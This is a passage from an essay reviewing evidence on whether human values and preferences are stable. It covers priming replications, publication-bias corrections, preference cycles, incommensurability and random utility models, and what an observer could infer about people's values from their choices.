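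*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 replications with 5,786 participants, all following the same preregistered plan. The main analysis used 19 of them, with 4,674 participants. This time, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 *more* matrices after recalling the Commandments. The plausible range ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out anything close to the original reduction. Trying to remember rules against stealing and lying should have made honesty weigh more in people's decisions, if any cue could. Perhaps the reminder had little effect because participants already knew what they thought about lying for money.

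### The average and the replications

Most close replications of social priming studies have failed. Mac Giolla and colleagues searched for every such replication and found 70, which tested 49 findings. At least one original author took part in 18 of them, and 12 of those succeeded. The average effect across the 18 was 0.40 standard deviations. Independent teams ran the other 52, and none succeeded. The average effect in these 52 was 0.002 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.03.

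If none of these primes worked, about one replication in 40 would still succeed by chance, or one or two out of 52, so getting none isn't surprising. Researchers may have chosen to replicate findings they already doubted, so other primes might have replicated more often. But the 49 findings include some of the most famous in the field.

Some defenders of priming argue that its effects are so sensitive to context that an outsider can easily fail to reproduce them. A team that has worked with a prime for years may know which words its students respond to. The psychologist Daniel Simons replies that a finding is of doubtful value if only its discoverers can reproduce it, under conditions they can't specify. This seems right. Someone trying to learn people's values from their behaviour couldn't correct for an effect that disappears when other researchers test for it, but would seldom need to.

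By contrast, Dai and colleagues concluded from a larger set of studies that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon". They combined 862 results from 351 studies that compared an incidental cue with a neutral one and measured what people did next. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations. Primes about money, marketing and finance, taken together, had one of the largest averages, at 0.47.

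Publication bias can produce such an average even when the true effect is zero. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments on a cue that has no effect, each with 20 people who see the cue and 20 who don't. About 25 experiments will find a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. With groups this small, an effect has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so those 25 effects will average nearly 0.8. If journals publish all 25 experiments and one in 40 of the rest, the published average will be close to 0.4.

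The real filter was probably less severe than that. The unpublished reports that Dai and colleagues found still averaged 0.26, against 0.39 for published ones. But unpublished reports that can be found may not be typical of the experiments that researchers abandoned. Researchers can also make a failed experiment look successful by leaving out some participants or reporting only the outcome that worked, which would produce the same inflated average with far fewer hidden studies.

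There are several ways to correct for the bias. Small studies need larger effects to reach significance, so if studies with weaker results stay hidden, the small studies that remain will report larger effects than the big ones. Some corrections use this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Others assume a rule about which results stay hidden and calculate the average that would remain if nobody had hidden them. Dai and colleagues tried both:

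| Correction | Average effect |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 |
| Bias grows in line with a study's standard error | 0.15 |
| Bias grows with the square of the standard error | 0.29 |
| Most results stay hidden unless significant in either direction | 0.27 |
| Most results stay hidden unless significant in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Significant results are 10,000 times as likely to appear | 0.14 |

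Dai and colleagues preferred the estimate of 0.27 to the estimate of 0.03 because some of the effects in their data were negative, but that isn't a strong reason. Researchers who measure several outcomes may report a negative effect on one because they found a positive effect on another. And a researcher who expects reminders of God to make people generous has more reason to write up an increase in generosity than a decrease.

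The 0.14 estimate is better evidence for a real effect. Its assumption is so extreme that the calculation relies almost entirely on nonsignificant results, and these still lean in the predicted direction. But results that narrowly missed significance would also lean that way if researchers had adjusted their analyses to try to reach it. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that how well any correction works depends on how common such practices were, which nobody knows. The corrections therefore can't settle whether the effect is real, but new experiments can if researchers commit to a plan beforehand and publish whatever they find.

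Only 13 of the results in Dai's data came from preregistered studies, and they averaged 0.02. Dai and colleagues think that 13 results are too few to be decisive, and that replicators make choices that can hide an effect. They are right that 13 is too few, since the plausible range for the preregistered average runs from −0.20 to 0.24. The 52 independent replications are harder to explain away.

The psychology blog post *Priming* (Replication Index, 2026) further objects that even a true average needn't describe any particular cue. On Dai's own figures, the effects vary around 0.37 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If they follow a bell curve, the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.2, and almost one in five would run in the opposite direction from the prediction. The blog also points out that 84% of the results came from cues that people could consciously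 perceive. Only 38% came from studies that questioned participants step by step afterwards to find out whether they had guessed the purpose. A visible cue may work simply by hinting at what the experimenter wants. Many of the studies measured things like puzzle scores, and a person who solves more anagrams after reading "succeed" hasn't necessarily come to care more about success.

### Raising one value and lowering its opposite

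*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) tested values more directly. The study started from Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges ten kinds of value in a circle. Neighbouring kinds, such as power and achievement, serve similar motives, while opposite kinds, such as achievement and benevolence, serve conflicting ones. The model draws on surveys in more than 70 countries, so it doesn't depend on priming experiments.

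If the model describes how people's motives work, changing one value should also change others. In their first experiment, Maio and colleagues tried to change people's values through value self-confrontation, in which participants receive feedback that makes them dissatisfied with how well they live up to a value. People usually respond by giving that value more importance. Maio and colleagues found that values with similar motives also became more important, opposing values became less important, and unrelated values stayed the same. For example, someone who came to care more about equality would also care more about world peace, less about wealth, and the same amount about politeness.

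The other four experiments primed people by reminding them of a value. Reminders of achievement made people do better at a puzzle and help the experimenter less, while reminders of benevolence had the opposite effects. Reminders of security made people tidier and less curious, and reminders of self-direction did the reverse.

This pattern is less likely than a single effect to have arisen by chance, because each kind of reminder had to push two behaviours in opposite directions, and Schwartz's model predicted those directions. But these were social priming experiments from a period when many such studies produced findings that later failed to replicate, and Maio and colleagues cited Vohs's money study as an example of the same process. The experiments need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

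The self-confrontation experiment is more promising because it didn't depend on an unnoticed cue. Someone who learns that she is less helpful than she thought has a reason to care more about helping. If she then cares less about getting ahead, an observer who records this is recording a change in her values rather than a momentary distortion. If the result holds up, it would also mean that the observer can't study her values one at a time, since anything that strengthens one may weaken competing values.

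Dai and colleagues found a hint that people's values limit the effects of primes. Words that named a behaviour or goal usually promoted it, but the effect disappeared, and may even have reversed, when experimenters had made that behaviour less worthwhile. Cues such as money or God didn't show this pattern. The evidence is thin because about nine in ten of the studies never varied how worthwhile the behaviour was, but it fits the idea that a cue can push people only towards something they already want.

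### Framing without priming

Muehlhauser and Helm's claim that people's surroundings sway their moral judgements rested entirely on priming experiments, and there is now little reason to believe it. Their other evidence, such as the swapped photographs and the disease problem, doesn't depend on those experiments. But priming also made framing look like one case of a much broader effect, in which almost any detail of a situation could change what people think is right.

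The philosopher Joshua Knobe thinks researchers should give up the idea that people's judgements are radically unstable. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) recalls that many researchers used to take framing and priming as evidence for this idea. He argues that framing needs a different explanation, because it has replicated and social priming hasn't. "Fake" is too strong for priming in general, since reading "nurse" does help people recognise "doctor". Knobe narrowed his claim to social psychology after a reader made a similar point.

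Knobe's alternative is that people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk and one kills a pedestrian. Many of us think that the killer deserves much more blame, that the other driver deserves fairly little, and that luck alone can't make such a difference to what they deserve. These can't all be true, but a person may hold all three for her whole life. Knobe says he has the same experience with the disease problem. The certain option seems right when he reads about lives saved, the gamble seems right when he reads about deaths, and it still seems obvious that the wording can't matter. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after we learn that it is one.

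Lichtenstein's student fits this description well, since his choices and his prices conflicted every time. Other findings fit it less well. Philosophers endorsed different moral principles depending on which dilemma they saw first, which looks more like an unsettled judgement. An arbitrary number may also shift what some people will pay for an unfamiliar wine, though that evidence is weak. Knobe's account is most convincing where the same person repeatedly gives the same conflicting answers. An experiment that shows each wording to a different group can't show that anyone does this.

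Where he is right, more data won't remove the conflict. An observer could average out the effects of smells and banknotes, but Lichtenstein's student might still choose one bet and put a higher price on the other, even if asked about the same two bets every day for a year.

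## What happens when a value combines several factors that have no ranking?

A person's valuations may also keep conflicting because she has never decided how much each of her reasons should count. Suppose a headteacher has one scholarship to award and wants to award it fairly. For her, fairness depends on how much the applicants need the money, how far they deserve it and how long they have waited for help. She scores three applicants out of ten on each factor:

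| Applicant | Need | Desert | Waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Clara | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The order is Anna, Ben, Clara on need, then Ben, Clara, Anna on desert, and Clara, Anna, Ben on waiting time. The headteacher has no view about how much each factor matters, so she compares the applicants in pairs and prefers whoever wins on more factors, like the person comparing flats feature by feature. Anna beats Ben on need and waiting time, and Ben beats Clara on need and desert. But Clara beats Anna on desert and waiting time, so whoever gets the scholarship, the headteacher prefers another applicant. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives an example of the same form, with universities that differ in research, teaching and outside influence.

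Fixed weights remove the cycle. If need counts for 50%, desert for 30% and waiting time for 20%, Anna's total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4, while Ben's is 6.2 and Clara's 4.7. These totals are a utility function, so the headteacher now prefers Anna to Ben, Ben to Clara, and therefore Anna to Clara. Counting wins produced a cycle because it ignored the size of each lead. Anna's seven-point lead over Clara on need counted the same as her one-point lead over Ben on waiting time.

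But the result depends on the weights:

| Weights (need, desert, waiting) | Anna | Ben | Clara | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.7 | Anna, Ben, Clara |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.3 | Ben, Clara, Anna |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 | Clara, Anna, Ben |

The scores don't determine which weights the headteacher should use. If she already has weights in mind, an observer could learn them from enough of her decisions. If she doesn't, the observer can still pick weights that fit her past decisions, but they may not fit the next one.

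Even two options can cause trouble. Nurmi describes a voter who judges candidates X and Y by five criteria on each of three issues:

| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education | Better on more issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
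| Better on more criteria | Y | Y | Y | ? |

X wins on three of the five criteria, but Y wins on all three issues. Nurmi takes this to mean that the voter has no preference between the candidates. It could also mean that she has two ways of forming a preference and hasn't chosen between them.

### Do people's preferences form cycles?

The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for cycles like the headteacher's by asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, as if they were choosing whichever partner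 was better on more factors. None had the opposite cycle. May argued that utility theory "cannot reflect, even to an approximation" what people prefer in many economic situations.

The absence of opposite cycles is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all the students (57) preferred the second partner to the third, and only the other five could have had a cycle in the opposite direction. Each student also answered each question only once, so some of the 17 may just have been wavering. The other 45 students' answers fit a ranking. More recently, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between potential partners, and report in *Transitive Mate Preferences* that four models with transitive preferences all explained the choices better than four models that allow cycles.

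The best-known evidence for cycles comes from gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) suggested that people might ignore small differences on an important factor but not large ones. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't fully trust the tests, so she goes by experience unless two applicants' scores differ by more than three points. Three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and have six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because they have more experience, but she prefers the third to the first because the third scored four points higher.

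Tversky designed five gambles to produce this pattern:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the odds hard to judge. Tversky tried out 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed likely to have cycles. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Six had cycles in their most frequent choices, and five of these cases were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

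Another student said he took the bigger prize when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. He doubted that this could make his preferences intransitive. In a second experiment, on college applicants, one student saw his own cycles and said he must have made a mistake, but he still thought the rule behind them was reasonable.

Tversky also proved that preferences can form cycles even when a person considers every factor. Suppose she compares two options factor by factor, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With three or more factors, she avoids cycles only if every advantage grows in exact proportion to the difference. If she counts a ten-point lead as more than twice the advantage of a five-point lead, her preferences will form a cycle among some set of options.

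*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) challenged the evidence for such cycles. Its example is an academic who always meets her student at whichever place is closest to where she taught that day. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although her ranking on any given day is consistent.

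Even with a ranking that changes from day to day, the percentages have to obey a limit. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. So if P(x,y) is the probability that she chooses x over y,

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

For the academic, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, so his sum is 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily have produced this excess. Of Tversky's eight students, only one broke limits of this kind by more than chance would explain. An earlier reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had found that even by Tversky's standard, which was based on majorities, only one of the violations was significant.

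Regenwetter and his colleagues also analysed 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies, including May's, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected for cycles and added two new sets of gambles. One student significantly violated the limits on two of the three sets, and none of the others did on any set.

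These results are a strong reply to the claim that people often have cyclic preferences at a single moment. But they don't give an observer a single ranking, unless the shifts are only random variation around a stable one. Suppose the headteacher goes by need on Mondays, desert on Wednesdays and waiting time on Fridays. Her preferences are never cyclic on any one day and her choices pass the test, but the options she chooses most often from each pair still form the original cycle.

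Some gambles may also produce cycles more reliably than Tversky's. Suppose lottery A is equally likely to pay $2, $4 or $9, B to pay $1, $6 or $8, and C to pay $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. If each lottery is drawn separately, A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and so does C of paying more than A. Someone who always prefers the lottery that will probably pay more therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that cycles can be the most common pattern, even after considering the possibility that preferences vary but are always transitive.

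Tversky's own explanation has fared worse. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of the rule that Tversky's employer uses. Researchers still disagree about what causes the violations that do occur. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare explanations in which people trade factors off with those in which they don't. On the present evidence, people can have cyclic preferences over options carefully chosen to produce them, but most people seem to avoid cycles most of the time.

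### Factors as voters

The headteacher's problem has the same form as an election in which each factor is a voter. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Whatever the voters' rankings, the rule produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
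- The overall order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides.

Counting wins breaks the first condition, as the scholarship showed. Adding up each option's ranks always produces a transitive order, but it breaks the third. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give an example with three flats ranked on seven features. The ranks add up to 13 for the first flat, 14 for the second and 15 for the third, so the first is best. If the second flat becomes unavailable, the totals change to 11 for the first and 10 for the third, so the third now beats the first even though neither flat has changed. An observer would see a reversal much like the one that a decoy causes.

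A third rule ranks the candidates by the most important factor and uses the others only to break ties. It gives a consistent ranking, but it violates the last condition. If need comes first, Anna gets the scholarship even if she needs it only slightly more than Ben and deserves it far less. Walasek and Brown describe the last condition as giving everyone's vote the same weight, but Arrow allowed some voters to have more influence than others, as long as none always got their way.

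Arrow's theorem applies to one person's factors only if she uses just the order of the options on each factor. The headteacher's weights avoid the problem because they use the sizes of the leads and compare a point of need with a point of desert. Limiting the possible rankings can also avoid it. For example, when someone sets the heating, comfort, cost and health may each have their own best temperature, with temperatures getting worse the further they are from it. Counting wins then never produces a cycle.

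The theorem also doesn't imply that everyone who relies on ranks will contradict herself. A person could always let one factor decide, or she might never meet a combination of options that produces a cycle. Walasek and Brown's claim that reversals and intransitivity are "an inevitable consequence" of having no common scale of value is therefore too strong.

### Is there a common currency of value?

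Whether Arrow's theorem is a problem for someone therefore depends on whether she can compare differences across factors. Walasek and Brown think people often can't. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite her work) of 62 and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. If research and teaching have no common measure, it makes no sense to ask whether a lead of 22 in h-index outweighs a lead of 3 in teaching rating.

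Walasek and Brown borrow the term "covering value" from the philosopher Ruth Chang for whatever value a person uses to compare options. They accept trade-offs within a covering value. For example, if outgoing and conscientious people both tend to teach well, a candidate's outgoing manner can make up for being a little less conscientious. But they deny that any higher value, such as utility or happiness, lets people compare covering values with one another. When two covering values conflict, people have to choose by one of them or count how many covering values each option is better on.

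The evidence for this is indirect. Walasek and Brown point out that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, but argue that several puzzling findings make more sense if there is no common scale. For example, the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. In experiments by Stéphane Deparis and colleagues, people choosing between flats with different rents and distances from the city centre could also say they were indifferent or couldn't compare the flats. They said they couldn't compare them almost 20% of the time, mostly when they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This is good evidence that apparent indifference may be something else, but in the other 80% or so of answers, people either preferred one flat or really were indifferent.

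Walasek and Brown also think that decoys affect choices by changing which covering value people use. They expect decoys to stop working if an experimenter tells people choosing a phone that battery life matters most. They offer this as a thought experiment rather than a result, and most other theories would predict the same, because someone who has been told what matters most has much less to trade off.

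The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she could reach this decision by a simple rule, without measuring her health and the pregnancy on one scale. But she would presumably hesitate if the added risk were 50%, so her rule must depend on the size of the risk. It could set a limit on acceptable risk, but to choose the limit, she would have to judge how much risk the cure is worth. People can apparently make rough comparisons between very different things, even if they have no exact rate for trading one against the other.

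### Unknown, vague or absent?

The headteacher's failure to rank Anna and Ben could mean that she has a ranking but hasn't discovered it, that her idea of fairness is too vague to settle the matter, or that she has no ranking at all. If she has a hidden ranking, an observer might find it by asking better questions.

Philosophers who think that some rankings are absent often rely on the small-improvement argument. Suppose a woman is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. She has thought about it for a long time, and neither seems better. The argument has five premises:

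1. The legal career isn't better than the musical one.
2. The musical career isn't better than the legal one.
3. The legal career would be better with an extra $1,000 a year.
4. Even with the extra $1,000, the legal career isn't better than the musical one.
5. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

If the careers were equally good, premises 3 and 5 would imply that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one, which contradicts premise 4. So the original two careers aren't equally good, and by premises 1 and 2 neither is better. The same test works for preferences. If the woman were indifferent between the two careers, an extra $1,000 would make her prefer the legal one.

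Joseph Raz (1986), in *The Morality of Freedom*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. He treats it as the mark of incommensurability that one option can be slightly improved and still not be better than the other. On his view, the woman's reasons permit either career, so neither choice is a mistake.

Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, from the terrible painter to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small difference in creativity can't make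 one painter comparable with Mozart and the next incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

This resembles the flawed argument that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang replies that her steps don't depend on vagueness, but her critics aren't convinced. If she is right, people could compare options without a common unit for measuring them, which would also undermine the conclusion that Walasek and Brown draw using her terminology.

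Others doubt the first two premises. The ignorance reply is that one career is better, but the woman can't tell which. Suppose a coffee drinker dislikes sugar but can only taste differences of at least 100 grains. She can't tell a cup with 150 grains from one with 80. If we replace the 150-grain cup with one that has 40, she notices the improvement, but still can't tell the new cup from the one with 80. Her answers match those in the small-improvement argument, even though the three cups have a complete ranking by sugar content.

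So a person's answers can't by themselves rule out a hidden ranking. The ignorance reply is more convincing for facts about the world, such as which career would make the woman happier, than for her preferences. If she has tried both careers and considered everything that matters to her, it is hard to say what would make it true that she secretly prefers one, unless she would reliably choose it.

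In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, like "bald". Music is clearly better if the lawyer's salary is low enough, and law is clearly better if it is high enough. At some salaries in between, it is neither true nor false that law is better. Premises 1 and 2 are then not true, so the small-improvement argument fails.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. If there were a range of salaries at which neither career was better, its upper edge would surely be vague. Near that edge, it would be indeterminate whether law was better, but false that music was. Broome thinks law would then have the stronger claim to being better, and that this is enough to make it better. But then it wouldn't be indeterminate whether law was better, so the edge couldn't be vague. Many critics object that having a stronger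 claim to being better may not be the same as being better.

An observer may find a vague ranking no easier to deal with than a missing one, because in both cases a forced choice will look like a definite preference.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

Mathematicians and economists have a way of representing incomplete preferences. Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962, and later work by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) represents a person's preferences between lotteries by a set of utility functions. She likes x at least as much as y exactly when

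u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set

If all the functions give x and y equal numbers, she is indifferent between them. If some put x higher and others put y higher, she does not rank them.

Suppose the headteacher regards all three sets of weights in the earlier table as reasonable. Anna, Ben and Clara are then unranked, because the order of each pair depends on which weights she uses. But she can still rank some children. David scores 1 on need, 9 on desert and 1 on waiting time, so his totals are 3.4, 5.0 and 2.6. Ben scores higher than David under all three sets of weights, even though David is more deserving. Using several sets of weights also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. Increasing Anna's desert score from 3 to 3.5 raises all three of her totals, to 6.55, 5.05 and 5.5, but she and Ben are still unranked.

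The headteacher may choose any applicant unless another applicant beats them under every set of weights. She can therefore choose Anna over Ben one day and Ben over Anna the next without contradicting herself, but she can't choose David over Ben. An observer who infers preferences from choices might conclude that she is indifferent between Anna and Ben, and wrongly predict that she would always choose Anna over Ben if Anna were slightly better.

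There is some dispute about compromise options. Eve scores 5.5 on every factor, so her total is 5.5 whatever the weights. No single applicant beats her under all three sets of weights, but she doesn't come first under any of them or any average of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi would rule her out, because he allows only options that come first under at least one of these sets or averages. This seems too strict, because a headteacher who can't settle on weights may reasonably prefer not to gamble on one set, and Eve's lowest total is higher than anyone else's.

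Incomplete preferences can still lead to losses over a series of choices. Suppose the woman has an offer of the better-paid legal job. She swaps it for the musical career, which is permissible because she doesn't rank the two, and then swaps that for the legal job without the extra $1,000. Each swap looks fine by itself, but she ends up with something worse than she started with. Someone indifferent between the musical career and the lower-paid legal job wouldn't have made the first swap, because they would prefer the legal job with the extra $1,000 to either.

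She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Once she has turned down the better-paid legal job, she refuses the ordinary one. Her choices then depend on her history as well as her current options, so an observer who sees only the last choice may wrongly conclude that she prefers music to law.

### Refusing to compare

Some people refuse to compare certain things at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a five-year-old boy with an expensive liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved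 the boy. In another version, where he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

Yet people seem to weigh lives against money whenever they decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a father decides not to pay $500 for a car safety feature that would reduce his daughter's risk of dying by one in 10,000. An economist might infer that he values her life at less than $5 million, because 10,000 × $500 = $5 million. The father would be horrified and say that no amount of money is worth her life.

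Raz's account explains why he might refuse the comparison without being a hypocrite. Raz points out that people may spend a month away from their spouse for a well-paid job but be insulted if a stranger offers them the same sum to stay away that long. On this view, refusing to sell time with one's spouse is part of valuing a marriage, and doesn't show that the person is unable to compare. As with Erna's apple, a utility function could treat the job and the stranger's offer as different outcomes, but only if the observer already knew that the difference mattered.

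Even so, refusals may depend on how someone asks the question, as they seemed to for the people Bartels and Medin studied. Someone who says a life has no price may still be willing to discuss how a hospital should divide its budget to save the most lives.

An observer could learn more from the father's other decisions. If his choices about smoke alarms, bicycle helmets and car features all imply a figure of around $5 million, it is hard to deny that he has a rate of exchange, whatever he says about it. If they imply $200,000 in one case and $50 million in another, even though he understood the risks and had the money, he probably doesn't have one.

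## Is the inconsistency only noise around stable values?

The father whose decisions imply $200,000 in one case and $50 million in another may still have one figure in mind and apply it erratically. He might misread one risk and rush his decision about the next. If all his inconsistencies are like this, an observer only needs more data to estimate the figure, because the errors will cancel out.

Economists model this idea with random utility. Each time a person chooses, she adds a random error to the fixed utility of each option and picks the higher total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927. In the logit model, the most common version today, the probability that she picks x over y is

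P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose soup has a utility of 2 for her, salad 1 and a sandwich 0. She then picks soup over salad 73% of the time, salad over a sandwich 73%, and soup over a sandwich 88%. If her errors on different occasions are unrelated, she will give different answers 39% of the time when someone asks her twice about soup and salad. If someone asks her once about each pair, her answers will form a cycle 13% of the time. Her utilities never change, though, and if she chooses between soup and salad 21 times, soup has about a 99% chance of winning the majority.

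So fixed values can produce a lot of inconsistency, but not every kind. In this model, the option she picks more often is always the one with the higher utility, so her most frequent choices can't form a cycle or change when only the wording changes. A modeller could let the errors depend on the wording, but an error that reliably favours one answer is a bias, and more data won't remove it.

Decoys are a problem for random utility models in general, because a successful decoy makes an existing option more popular. In these models, a new option can take choices away from the others, but it can't make any of them more popular unless it changes their utilities or errors. For example, suppose two flats have the same utility, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If a third flat with a utility one point lower is added, the logit model gives the first two 42% each and the new one 16%.

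The logit model also predicts mistakes that people rarely make. If an extra dollar adds only 0.1 to an option's utility, the model predicts that people will choose $10 over $11 about 48% of the time. Almost nobody would, because the comparison is easy. The size of the error must therefore depend on how hard the options are to compare, as well as on how close they are in value.

The word "error" can mislead here, because the same formula fits a woman who misreads the menu and one who wants soup on cold days. An observer who averages the second woman's choices will learn what she usually wants, which may not be what she wants today.

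### Do people's values last?

The best evidence for stable values comes from asking people what matters to them in general. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, about the 20 values in a version of Schwartz's model. Participants repeatedly saw five values and picked the most and least important. On average, a value's importance in the first survey had a correlation of 0.55 with its importance in the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that the person who cared more about a value in the first survey, out of any two people, still cared more two years later about 69% of the time. For personality traits, such as sociability, the average correlation was 0.75, which corresponds to about 77%.

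People's most important values were more stable than this. For wealth, the correlation was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance, but only 0.25 around the 20th. Across all 20 values, the average at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for traits. The main exceptions were values concerning caring, dependability and security, which most people thought important. More than half of the people who took the first survey had dropped out by the last one. Those who stayed were older and cared more about security and following rules, and their values may also have been more stable than average.

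People can reorder their values within minutes, so some of the apparent change over two years is probably noise. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had 101 people rank Schwartz's ten basic values twice in one short session. The first-place value changed in 54% of cases and the sixth-place value in 81%. This is roughly what random utility models predict, since small errors can swap values of similar importance. When the values had the same labels both times, about 78% of pairs stayed in the same order. Agreement was much higher when another 100 people instead picked the best and worst values from small sets (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.55 for ranking).

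But about a third of the participants saw different labels the second time, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" instead of "benevolence". For them, agreement fell to 0.31 for ranking and 0.41 for the other method. Random error can't explain this drop, because participants in general rated some values higher under one label than the other. For example, they rated security higher under its own name than as "clean, national security, social order". Framing may partly explain this, but the labels also differ in meaning, since few people think of cleanliness when they hear "security".

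Over longer periods, values do change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used an 18-year study of German peace activists and a 26-year survey of the general population. Values kept changing until about the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. As people got older, they tended to care more about other people, security and tradition, and less about success and power. Such changes are compatible with high correlations, because people can all change in the same direction while their order relative to one another stays the same. They also pose little problem for an observer, who can update what he knows about someone every few years.

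A value may also be stable because nobody has questioned it. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin describe experiments by Gregory Maio and James Olson in which people's values changed when they had to give reasons for them. People who already had good arguments for a value didn't change it. Even a well-supported value may not settle particular choices. Someone can rate honesty and kindness highly all her life without deciding when to lie to a friend.

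### The same person on different tests

People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks can be stable even when their choices are inconsistent. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that included 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, and others were about how much they smoked, drank or gambled. The rest were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a simulated balloon that might burst, and most of these paid real money.

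After six months, 109 people took the tests again. Their first and second results correlated at an average of 0.68 for self-described willingness to take risks and 0.46 for the behavioural tasks. A general factor summarising what the measures had in common correlated at 0.85 across the two rounds, but it captured hardly anything from the behavioural tasks. Those tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another, so people who took more risks with the balloon were barely more likely to do so with the lotteries.

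Noise can lower such correlations, but only so far. If two tests measure the same thing, the correlation between them should be about

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. If we use 0.46 as the reliability of each behavioural task, their correlation should be around 0.46, far above 0.08. When Frey and colleagues corrected for noise, the correlations rose, but there was still a clear gap between the behavioural tasks and the other measures.

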